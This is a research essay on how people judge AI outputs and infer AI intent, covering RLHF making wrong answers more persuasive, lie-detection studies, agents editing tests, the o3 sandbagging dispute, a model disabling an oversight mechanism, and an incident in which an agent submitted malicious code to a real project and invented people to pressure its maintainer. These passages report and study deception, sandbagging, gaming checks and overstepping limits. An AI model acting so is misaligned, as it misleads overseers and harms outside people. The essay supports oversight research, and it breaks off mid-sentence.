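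In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. A third version gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with no reasons, and most confident in those with long explanations. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons.

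The experiment made it harder than usual to tell right answers from wrong ones, because each answer appeared with "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" regardless of how confident the model was. But this was true for explanations of every length, so it doesn't explain why the extra reasons didn't help. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and a longer explanation of an unfamiliar subject gives readers more claims to believe, though they may not be able to check them.

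The wording about certainty had a large effect. When Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's actual confidence, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is a simulation based on selected data, since nobody had used a system that always matched its wording to its confidence. It is still some of the best evidence that a few honest words about uncertainty can help more than a paragraph of reasons.

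Wording that sounds certain without good reason can make readers less likely to report errors. Park, Deng and colleagues varied the tone of the reasoning using phrases such as "without doubt" or "perhaps". A confident tone reduced the odds that a reader would report an error by about 40%, but didn't measurably change how much people trusted the system, so a questionnaire about trust would have missed the effect. The estimate covers sound and flawed reasoning together, so the tone may have made readers less suspicious in general rather than worse at recognising flaws.

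The effect of format is harder to assess. Lim and colleagues showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats and planted a single error in some examples. They report that people preferred the more structured formats but were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step text.

| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct reasoning | Planted error located | Willing to rely on it (1–5) |
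|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Sub-questions answered in order | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
| A general template, then applied | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |

The difference in preference is only two people, since 26% of 50 is 13 and 22% is 11. The false-alarm rates also seem to come from about two dozen judgements each, as 7.7% is probably 2 out of 26 and 20.8% is probably 5 out of 24. The difference between those rates could easily be chance.

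The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% for locating errors is too large to dismiss that way. But the planted error had to be different in each format, so the errors in the plain text may have been easier to find. Structure also isn't always a hindrance, since people located 90.5% of the errors when the model had split the problem into sub-questions.

Participants judged the formats more sensibly than the main result implies. They rated plain text the easiest to understand and the format they would rely on most, and 16 of the 50 chose it as the best for noticing errors, more than chose any other format. But they agreed little on which step had led most directly to the answer, even in formats designed to make the structure obvious, with chance-corrected agreement between 0.11 and 0.37.

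### When approval becomes a training signal

The usual way to train models on raters' verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. People compare or score a model's outputs.
2. A separate *reward model* learns to predict their verdicts.
3. Further training pushes the original model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on RLHF, describes the method's effect mainly as a change in style. Style can also raise raters' confidence without improving their judgement. Companies may not know how reliable raters' verdicts are. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review that found most major RLHF papers don't report how often raters agreed.

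Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how RLHF affected raters' accuracy. In one task, a small language model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers judged these answers, with three minutes per question. In the other task, a small model wrote a program. Ten students with programming experience judged these programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them. Raters saw outputs from before and after training but weren't told which were which.

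The story task had two versions. In one, the reward model learned from users' general preferences between chatbot answers, and in the other it learned from people's judgements of arguments like these. The programming task had no reward model. The researchers had noticed that people usually tested a program with two or three simple cases, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

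| Task and source of reward | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Story questions, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. On the story questions, raters did worse than chance when the reward came from judgements of arguments. When it came from general preferences, raters became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′ fell from about 0.5 to 0.1) and more inclined to accept answers (c fell from about −0.15 to −0.6). These d′ and c values are rough calculations from the published rates.

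Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to reject, and one began by defending answer A and ended by defending B. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. Readers in Park, Deng and colleagues' experiment caught contradictions most often, so training had removed some of the most useful signs of a bad answer. The model's programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions, so raters relied more on their own tests. One program passed every test its raters wrote but only 27% of the full set.

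Raters tried about as hard after training as before. But they had only three minutes, and the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. So raters mostly had to judge the argument without checking it against the story.

The story experiment has a serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model was never given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was. The software also cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. For most questions, the model being trained could therefore learn to argue well for a guess but not to answer correctly.

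Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the version with general preferences, but gave both models the full story, used a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they used the newer model without giving both models the full story, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the full story.

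The original team replied that it had limited the information on purpose, because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help, and that the original paper never mentions the restriction. Their objection seems right, since a company would treat it as a bug if its system cut off most of the text its model needed.

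The finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models still stands, and it shows how badly persuasive text can mislead readers who have little time to check it. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such text. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk, and they reran only one of the three setups. They found less severe flaws in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short.

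They also didn't repeat the human part of the study after retraining the model. It was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody knows whether people would find those errors easier or harder to spot than the ones it made before. A model can become more accurate overall while its wrong answers become more convincing, and measuring accuracy alone wouldn't show this.

The effect of training seems to depend largely on how closely the reward follows the truth. When Wen and colleagues trained models directly on whether the output was correct, the models improved and their errors misled people far less often. At the other extreme, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models rewarded only for changing a listener's beliefs. In one set of tests with listeners who were hard to persuade, the model invented about one claim per game before training and more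 than six after 100 training steps. The listeners were apparently simulated, so it is unclear how many of those claims a person would have believed.

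## How raters decide whether a model is being honest

A reader who notices a false claim in a model's answer still has to decide whether the model was lying or mistaken. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on how well people make this judgment about each other, but few experiments have asked people to make it about AI systems.

### How well people detect each other's lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 studies in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. In a typical experiment, about 40 people each judged 16 short statements from 16 speakers. Half the statements were lies, and the judges had no training and no way to check the facts.

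On average, people were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They believed 61% of the true statements and caught 47% of the lies. The average d′ was 0.24, less than half that of Ana, the invented rater who missed most lies. The 61% and 47% rates imply a c of about −0.2, so people leaned slightly towards believing what they heard, but their main problem was that they could barely tell lies from truths.

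Some groups did better, with the best averaging 73%, but Bond and DePaulo think chance is the most likely explanation for such scores. They later looked at individuals, and according to Science News' *Lie defectives*, the best scored about 75%, no better than the luckiest guessers would have done.

Experience doesn't seem to help much either. In 20 direct comparisons, people whose jobs expose them to lies, such as police officers, judges and auditors, were no more accurate than other people. Across all the studies, these experts judged 52% of statements truthful, compared with 56% for non-experts. Experience may therefore make people more suspicious (a change in c) without making them better at telling lies from truths (d′). One likely reason is that they lack feedback, as do people who rate agents' work. For example, a detective who believes a false alibi may never learn it was false.

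The best-known explanation for why people tend to believe what they are told is *truth-default theory*, by the communication researcher Timothy Levine. As Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024) summarise it in *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems*, people treat what they hear as true unless something seems suspicious. They usually don't consider whether a statement is honest. Experiments may understate the effect because they ask participants to judge whether each statement is a lie, whereas nobody asks a developer to do that when an agent reports "Fixed. All tests pass."

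Bond and DePaulo add a social reason. Calling a statement a lie implies that the speaker is a liar, and people are reluctant to make that serious accusation. This fits their finding that people judged 65% of statements truthful when they were talking to the speaker, compared with about 56% when they watched the speaker talk to someone else.

### What a lie looks like in writing

Raters who judge AI systems usually have only text. This may matter less than one would expect, because people in Bond and DePaulo's analysis detected lies about as well from written transcripts as from audio or from video with sound, and better than from silent video. Only a few experiments made these comparisons.

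People use cues to judge honesty. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) compared 66 features of speakers' behaviour with how often people thought the speakers were lying. Speakers who seemed incompetent were much more likely to be disbelieved (a correlation of 0.59). Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact. In text, people can look for missing detail, contradictions, too much or too little confidence, and an odd tone.

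People's accuracy may be low because they look for the wrong cues or because lies don't produce reliable ones. The second reason seems to explain a lot. Researchers have tested at least 158 possible cues, mostly in face-to-face settings, and found that most had no link to lying and the rest were usually weak.

*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) tested cues to deception in written German and English arguments. The researchers asked people to argue for a statement and report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if the writer didn't believe the statement, even if the statement was true. Because writing an argument can change the writer's mind, later versions of the study recorded beliefs before and after writing.

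Earlier research had proposed many signs of lying in text, including fewer words, fewer details, less use of "I" and more negative emotion. Some of these signs conflict, since both "maybe" and "definitely" are supposed to be more common in lies. In all three sets of arguments, such cues had a negligible link to deception. In other researchers' English texts, some cues were weakly linked to lying, but the cues differed between collections. Software that had detected deception well in those texts did little better than chance on the new arguments.

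This is good evidence against a universal set of cues, but it is less informative about accounts of events. Someone arguing for a view they reject can use the same facts as a sincere supporter, but someone inventing a holiday has no memories to describe, so the account may lack detail. An agent's report is closer to an account of events than to an argument.

A much larger review found more encouraging results. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 3,653 programs trained to detect lies in text and estimated an average accuracy of 74%. Single cues were much less accurate, with word-count measures reaching about 55% and the presence of checkable details about 60%. The wording therefore seems to contain some evidence of deception, but it takes many weak cues together to make it useful.

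Even 74% probably overstates how well this would work in practice. Only 12% of the studies used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, and only 24% of the programs were tested on data from a different source than their training data. The most common task was spotting fake reviews. Lies inside mostly true statements are harder to detect, and the best program in *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) reached only 64% on them. A misleading agent report is likely to be of this kind, with several accurate claims and one false one.

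People can check answers against known facts and still misjudge who is telling the truth. Hazra and Majumder (2023), in *To Tell The Truth*, studied 150 rounds of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person. Four judges heard true facts about that person, then questioned the contestants. They picked the real one 41% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. Hazra and Majumder identify ambiguity, overconfidence and half-truths as useful cues for spotting lies. In one example, a contestant brings up Pennsylvania when the conversation is about Tennessee.

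The game made the judges' task unusually hard, though, because all three contestants shared a payment for every wrong vote. The real person had to answer truthfully but earned more by seeming fake.

### Do these cues carry over to models?

Most explanations of why certain cues suggest lying depend on what lying is like for a person. Some of the explanations in the table come from Velutharambath and colleagues' review. The answers in the last column are educated guesses.

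| Supposed sign of lying | Why a person might show it | Does the reason apply to a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer sights, times and places | An invented event leaves no memories to describe | Probably not. A model can easily invent such details. |
| Shorter, simpler sentences | Lying takes mental effort | Probably not. A model's style depends largely on its training and prompt. |
| Less use of "I" | The liar wants distance from the lie | Probably not, for the same reason. |
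| Vague claims that are hard to check | The liar is afraid of getting caught | Possibly. Training that penalises false claims only when someone can check them could teach a model to be vague. |

Some evidence suggests that models' false statements lack the cues usually found in human lies. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and a language model rewrote statements to fool a program trained to detect lies. When people tried to make true statements look false, they added the cues that theories of deception predict. The model almost completely failed at this, but it was better than people at making lies look true. The model was instructed to edit people's statements, so the experiment doesn't show what its own lies would look like.

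*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review, cites a finding by Sui and colleagues that models' made-up answers were more coherent and more like stories than their accurate ones. Readers tend to trust a coherent story, so coherence could mislead them.

Contradictions are probably still worth looking for, because AI assistants sometimes struggled to defend a wrong answer coherently in the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). But a contradiction shows only that something is wrong, since an honest model can also contradict itself. Training can also remove this cue, as it did when Wen and colleagues rewarded models for convincing readers.

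It is also unclear whether people's tendency to believe what others tell them extends to chatbots. Accusing a chatbot of lying is less awkward than accusing a person, and some readers distrust machines from the start. Both should make people more suspicious. But most of a chatbot's everyday answers may be fine, and doubting every sentence is tiring, so people may still believe chatbots by default.

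Jones and colleagues found little sign that people initially distrusted AI assistants. People relied on them heavily in the first few conversations, and less only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In one experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. The AI advisers may have argued better, so this difference doesn't prove that people considered them more honest.

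The way people discover lies in daily life may apply to AI models better than behavioural cues do. According to research that Bond and DePaulo cite, people rarely say they caught a lie from the liar's behaviour at the time. They usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or someone else. An agent's log can provide such evidence much sooner. It can show that the agent's report is false, but the rater still has to decide whether the agent knew that.

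### When people say that a machine lied

People readily say a machine lied if they know what it believed. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, gave 333 Americans a story about Ken, a hotel receptionist. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he tells a guest that she isn't in the hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot that could make its own decisions. In some versions, the manager had gone out without Ken knowing, so his statement was accidentally true.

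| Version of the story | Said Ken lied | Said Ken intended to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Human, false statement | 92% | 83% |
| Robot, false statement | 92% | 85% |
| Human, accidentally true statement | 75% | 97% |
| Robot, accidentally true statement | 64% | 78% |

The figures for intent are calculated from Kneer's published regression. When the statement was false, people judged the human and the robot almost identically. When it was accidentally true, they were clearly less willing to say that the robot, rather than the human, intended to deceive. The gap in lying judgements, 75% to 64%, could be due to chance. People blamed the robot as much as the human.

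Most participants therefore thought that a true statement could be a lie, which means they were judging honesty separately from correctness. But the story told them what Ken thought. A rater reading an agent's report has to infer what the agent thought, and this is usually the hard part. The experiment shows how people apply the concept of lying to machines, but it doesn't test whether they can detect a machine's lies.

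Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested similar judgements about harm instead of lying. In their scenario, a farm manager called Jarvis uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is a person, a company or a robot, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. People's judgements of how wrong the action was depended heavily on whether Jarvis knew, but the kind of agent had no detectable overall effect. Kneer reports that most people also refused to put the robot's "knowledge" in quotation marks, so they apparently meant the word literally.

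People object to some kinds of machine deception more than others. *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (Brewer Gillham, 2024) describes an experiment in which people accepted a robot's lie to spare someone pain but not a robot's deception about its own abilities. According to Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*, the 498 participants rated a robot that concealed an ability or internal state as more deceptive than one that lied about the world or one that pretended to have an ability or feeling. An agent that hides what it can do may therefore seem more dishonest than one that says something false.

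These experiments used invented robots, whereas Zhan and colleagues surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States who said they had received deceptive answers from it. The most common complaints were that answers were oversimplified (54%) or outdated (42%), though an outdated answer can be honest.

The researchers deliberately used a broad definition of deception in the survey. It required no intent, and their categories included oversimplified and outdated answers, so the results can't show that people call any bad answer a lie. When asked who was responsible, 50% of participants chose ChatGPT's designers and 21% chose ChatGPT itself. Many users may therefore think of a misleading answer as a product fault, even if they would call Ken the robot a liar.

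### Testing people with deceptive models

Jones and colleagues came closer to testing people with known lies, because they instructed AI assistants to argue for wrong answers. Participants first answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth.

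When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a reliably helpful assistant 67% of the time and a reliably wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, though Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. Several conversations with a deceptive assistant therefore didn't teach people to distrust it unless they also saw the correct answers.

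These figures measure whether people followed advice. Someone might reject an answer because they thought the assistant was honestly mistaken, or accept it without considering honesty. The participants' scores therefore can't be converted into a d′ for detecting lies.

In other recent experiments, researchers asked about honesty or manipulation more directly, but the designs have gaps. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), every participant talked to the same manipulative AI agent and rated how sincere it was and whether it had good intentions. There was no honest agent for comparison. The researchers did ask participants beforehand how honest they thought AI assistants were in general, which helps separate distrust of this agent from distrust of all AI assistants.

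*AI Watchdog* (2026) used a more suitable mix of messages. Each of its 150 participants saw 28 messages from an assistant, ten of which contained scripted attempts to manipulate them, and could flag any that seemed manipulative. This design could provide hit and false-alarm rates for manipulation, but not for lying, because a message can push someone towards a choice without saying anything the system takes to be false.

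A direct test would show people honest and deceptive statements from the same model, with good evidence of what the model believed, and ask which statements were lies. The models that Cooney and colleagues trained to hide secrets could supply the statements. Some participants could also see a reasoning trace or a log, to test whether it helped them distinguish lies from honest statements (d′) or only changed how readily they called a statement a lie (c). Nobody seems to have published this experiment, so the 54% figure for people judging other people has no counterpart for people judging AI systems.

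### Predicting deception from a reasoning trace

The raters in the prediction test by Yuan and colleagues were language models, so the test does not provide that missing counterpart. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, answered three differently worded prompts and was right 97% of the time on traces that led to honest choices, but 53% of the time on those that led to deceptive ones.

Also, the model that wrote the traces was recommending what to do in a dilemma, so its deceptive answers were recommendations to deceive someone else, not lies to the reader. In one dilemma, a babysitter has given a chicken sandwich to the child of strict vegetarians, and the parents ask who ate it. In the trace, the model lists points for and against each option, and describes the babysitter claiming to have eaten the sandwich as a "direct lie" and a worse ethical violation than shifting the blame to the child.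 It then recommends that lie, though a human reader could easily have predicted the opposite from the trace.

The gap between 97% and 53% has at least two possible explanations, and both fit the numbers.

First, Gemini leaned strongly towards predicting honesty (a c of about −0.9). If the bell-curve assumptions hold, it would have scored about 84% on both kinds of trace with a neutral cut-off.

The second is that many of the deceptive traces contained no useful evidence. Suppose that just under half of them looked exactly like honest traces and the rest were obviously deceptive. Gemini would mistake nearly all of the first group for honest traces and catch all of the second, which would also give about 53%. In that case, a stricter cut-off would do more harm than good, because it would misjudge about two honest traces for every extra deceptive one it caught.

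Both explanations have some support. The models in the study chose honesty in about 80% of dilemmas when they answered without reasoning first, so a predictor that expected honesty would usually be right. But half of the test sample was deceptive, so the same expectation would often be wrong there. Velutharambath and colleagues also found that language models, including larger ones, tended to judge human texts truthful. The balanced lists of pros and cons in many traces support the second explanation. Deceptive choices also changed more often than honest ones when the model repeated a dilemma, so some may have been close calls.

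Yuan and colleagues repeated the test on three models, keeping the first 1,000 words of each trace. Some of these longer extracts revealed the choice.

| Model that wrote the traces | Honest choices predicted | Deceptive choices predicted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | 95% | 70% | 2.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 30B | 99% | 81% | 3.2 | −0.7 |
| Olmo 7B | 93% | 73% | 2.1 | −0.4 |

The d′ and c values are calculated from the published rates. The leaning towards honesty remained in all three cases, even though some traces revealed the answer. Asking for a probability instead of a binary choice would help separate the explanations, because it would show how well Gemini could do with other cut-offs.

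Researchers could also give the same traces to people. Truth-default theory suggests that people would tend to predict honesty too, but asking them to look for deception in a machine's reasoning might make them tend to predict deception instead.

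## How raters infer intent from a record of actions

A rater can see from a log that an agent edited a test, and from its report that it didn't mention the edit. To conclude that the agent was cheating, the rater has to infer what it was trying to achieve from what it did. People readily make such inferences, even from very little information. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving in and around a rectangle, then asked them to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, usually people.

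The shapes had no goals, so the students imagined every goal they reported. An agent is a harder case because it does have a goal, which the rater has to work out.

### Reasoning backwards from actions

Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum described this kind of reasoning mathematically in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). Planning starts with a goal and works out what to do. Inverse planning starts with what someone did and works out which goals would have made it a sensible thing to do. It uses Bayes' rule:

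P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term, the *prior*, is how likely the goal seemed before anyone saw the actions. The term before it, the *likelihood*, is how probable those actions would be if the agent had that goal.

To get the likelihood, the model assumes that agents usually choose actions that serve their goals:

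P(action | goal, situation) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

β measures how reliably the agent picks good actions. If β is 0, the agent acts at random and its goals can't be inferred from its actions. In the experiments, people watched a figure move through a simple maze and judged which of three targets it was heading for. Their judgements closely matched the model's predictions.

Inferring intent from actions works less well when the agent is erratic. Someone who walks around a wall to reach a door probably wants to go through the door, but an agent that tries twenty things in a row may do one of them for no good reason. The agent's situation also includes its instructions and beliefs, but a log rarely records the beliefs.

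### The edited test in numbers

In the delivery-charge example, a developer asks an agent to repair failing code, and the agent changes the test instead. Suppose there are three possible explanations:

- The agent was cheating. It wanted a passing test and didn't care whether the code was right.
- It misread the task, and thought the developer wanted the code and the test to agree, whichever had to change.
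- It believed the test was wrong.

The numbers below are invented. The rater initially thinks that cheating is unlikely but that a cheating agent would very probably edit the test.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of editing the test | Prior × chance | After reading the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Misread the task | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Believed the test was wrong | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

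The last column divides each product by their sum, 0.35. The edit is evidence of cheating, because a cheat is 2.7 times as likely as an innocent agent to make it. But innocent agents were so much more common to begin with that the rater should still think innocence more than three times as likely as cheating. The log doesn't help the rater choose between the two innocent explanations, because the edit is equally likely under both.

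The answer depends heavily on the rater's prior. A rater who began with a 2% suspicion of cheating would end at 5%, and one who began at 30% would end at 53%. The two could argue about the log without noticing that their disagreement comes from their priors.

It is better to rerun the agent with the line "Do not edit tests" added to its instructions. Suppose a cheating agent would still edit the test 60% of the time, an agent that had misread the task would do so 5% of the time, and one that believed the test was wrong would do so 10% of the time.

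| Explanation | Before the rerun | Chance of editing again | If it edits again | If it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 0.23 | 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Misread the task | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Believed the test was wrong | 0.34 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

A second edit to the test is strong evidence of cheating, because an innocent agent would rarely make one. Stopping after the first edit is weaker evidence of innocence, because a cheating agent would also stop 40% of the time. Stopping is also more likely, since on these numbers the agent edits the test again only 19% of the time.

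The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.6. If a cheating agent recognised the new line as a check, it might edit the test only 10% of the time, and even a second edit would then raise the probability of cheating only to 0.29. The calculation also assumes that the explanation is a lasting trait of the model. If the model cheats in some runs and misreads the task in others, a rerun is better evidence of what it tends to do than of what it did the first time. Finally, the method divides belief only among the explanations on the rater's list. If the agent edited the test for a reason not on the list, such as having no permission to change the code, every figure in both tables is misleading.

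### Lessons from a chimp

Researchers who study real models have to find out how often a model would do the same thing for a mundane reason, because they can't invent the likelihoods. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that many researchers studying *scheming* hadn't done this. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

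Those attempts seemed to go well at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and on seeing a swan for the first time she signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as evidence that she could combine words to express something new, but she may have been signing about the water and then about the bird.

The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped for similar results from his own chimpanzee, Nim. He recorded every interaction and spent long hours reviewing the videos and the numbers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. He also proposed that Nim had merely learned to keep making signs for things he liked until somebody gave him one. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and was mostly "give", "orange", "me" and "eat" in varying order.

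Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in the scheming studies, and each of them damages a different part of the calculation above.

Anecdotes give a distorted picture of a model's behavior. If a researcher runs a model a thousand times and publishes only the most sinister transcript, readers can't tell how often the model behaves that way.

Without a control condition, raters can't tell how likely an action is under each explanation of intent. In one study, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and that nothing else mattered. The model then learned that its developers wanted something different, and sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. A scheming model might do that, but so might an obedient one that took its instructions literally. Unless the test is also run without the instruction, nobody can say how much the result should raise suspicion.

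*Mentalistic wording* describes an action in a way that already assumes intent. For example, "the model hid its abilities" assumes that the model gave wrong answers on purpose, while "the model gave wrong answers after reading the notice" describes only what happened. Summerfield and colleagues also complain that researchers didn't define scheming clearly enough, and so had to rely on recognising it when they saw it.

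They say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously, and most of their criticism seems fair to the studies they discuss. But the comparison with apes also shows that the problem is much easier with models. Terrace couldn't return Nim to the same moment and change one thing the trainer did, but researchers can do almost exactly that with a model, as often as their budget allows. The criticism also applies to the claim that "the model was only confused", which is about the model's state of mind too and needs the same kind of test.

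### Did o3 fail on purpose?

A dispute about OpenAI's reasoning model o3 shows how hard that test can be. In the experiment, a model reads documentation and then answers arithmetic questions. The documentation says that if a model scores above 50%, the developers won't deploy it and will train it to forget what it knows about arithmetic. Both o3 and DeepSeek's R1 sometimes responded by getting answers wrong on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

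The model may have been trying to help the user, although the obvious reading is that it wanted to avoid the consequences. In one version, the prompt began by saying that the user wanted to see whether the model could be deployed. The model might have concluded from this that the user wanted it to pass, and that passing meant scoring below 50%.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) concluded that o3 was at least partly avoiding the consequences. A second team, practising how to establish a model's motives, later built a similar test and concluded that confusion about what the user wanted fully explained the sandbagging in both models. A researcher from the first team objected, and the two sides reviewed each other's evidence.

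| What the experimenters changed | What happened | What this counts against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved the notice to a changelog, which said that the policy still applied but models shouldn't see it | R1 and o3 stopped sandbagging | A wish to avoid the consequences that operates whenever the model knows about them | A weaker or more selective wish |
| Removed the line about deployment, lengthened the documentation and marked the notice as being for developers only | R1 and o3 stopped sandbagging | The same | The same |
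| Told o3 more and more explicitly not to sandbag | Sandbagging fell gradually | Neither side's explanation | Both |
| Changed the consequence of a high score | o3 sandbagged only to avoid losing deployment or knowledge | A general belief that high scores were unwelcome | Confusion caused by the line about deployment |
| Changed the consequence, using prompts without that line | With many of the prompts, o3 still sandbagged to avoid those consequences, but not others | Confusion caused by the line | A misreading with some other cause |

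The second team's changes were clever because they left the consequences in place and never told the model to do its best. If o3 had been intent on being deployed, we would expect it to have kept sandbagging. The team had designed the changes for R1 and tried them on o3 only once, so the team hadn't searched for a version that gave the answer it wanted.

The first team's researcher replied that some set of changes will almost always make bad behaviour disappear, even in a model deliberately trained to sandbag. This is a good point, but it would be stronger if the changes had been arbitrary. A more specific weakness of the changelog is that its note that models shouldn't see the threshold also suggests the developers want an honest measurement, which is close to telling the model to give them one.

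The last row of the table is the most important. The second team had argued that only consequences about deployment clashed with the prompt, so only those consequences could confuse the model. The first team then tested prompts that didn't mention deployment, with 200 samples per condition, and the second team accepted that the results answered its objection.

It also conceded that its original conclusion about o3 had been too strong, because the behavior it had observed in its own version of the test was consistent with confusion but the evidence was far from conclusive. It remained confident about R1, whose full reasoning it could read. The first team had claimed only that some of o3's sandbagging came from avoiding the consequences, so by the end the two sides mainly disagreed about how much of it did. A mixture seems most likely. o3 may have preferred to avoid the consequences but acted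 on that preference only when the documents could be read as permitting it.

Asking a model about its motives wouldn't have settled this. When o3 read transcripts of its own sandbagging, it concluded that nobody would believe it had been confused. But a model judging a transcript may not have access to whatever drove the model that produced it, even if they are the same model. In another of the second team's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking took a shortcut that looked forbidden. It called the shortcut legitimate 80% of the time when asked about it as its own action, but never when it read the same transcript as somebody else's work.

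Reruns can also reveal motives that raters would be unlikely to guess. In one test, R1 covered up tampering with an evaluation 47% of the time when the notes it found said that an earlier instance of itself was responsible, but 7% of the time when they named a human developer. It was apparently trying to be consistent with itself. In another test, Kimi K2.5 was improving an email to investors when it discovered that the company's main customer used the product to spy on a population. It added a warning 65% of the time. Removing the ethical problem reduced this to 35%, and the rate came close to zero only when several reasons were removed at once, so the behaviour had no single motive.

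### An attack on a real software project

A year after publishing *Lessons from a Chimp*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to investigate an incident in its own testing. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times on seven models, with internet access enabled and the developers' misuse safeguards disabled. The agents were supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, agents in ten of the runs acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

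It is hard to invent fake people by accident, so this looks like stronger evidence of bad intent than an edited test. But the actions barely distinguish between the two most important explanations. The agent may have known the maintainer was real and not cared, or it may have thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise. It would try to deceive the maintainer in either case, though in the second the deception would be like a bluff in poker, which doesn't make the player a dishonest person. Even the agent's attempt to make its earlier activity look harmless after someone questioned the code fits both explanations.

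In the first report, UK AISI said the evidence was mixed and it couldn't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. It partly excused the agent because a faulty prompt had led it, in some runs, to believe that the task had no permitted solution. But the agent also broke the limits in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

### Changing what the model knows

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, went back to the same transcript in October and tested the explanations by rerunning it. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then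 they did two things with each edited summary:

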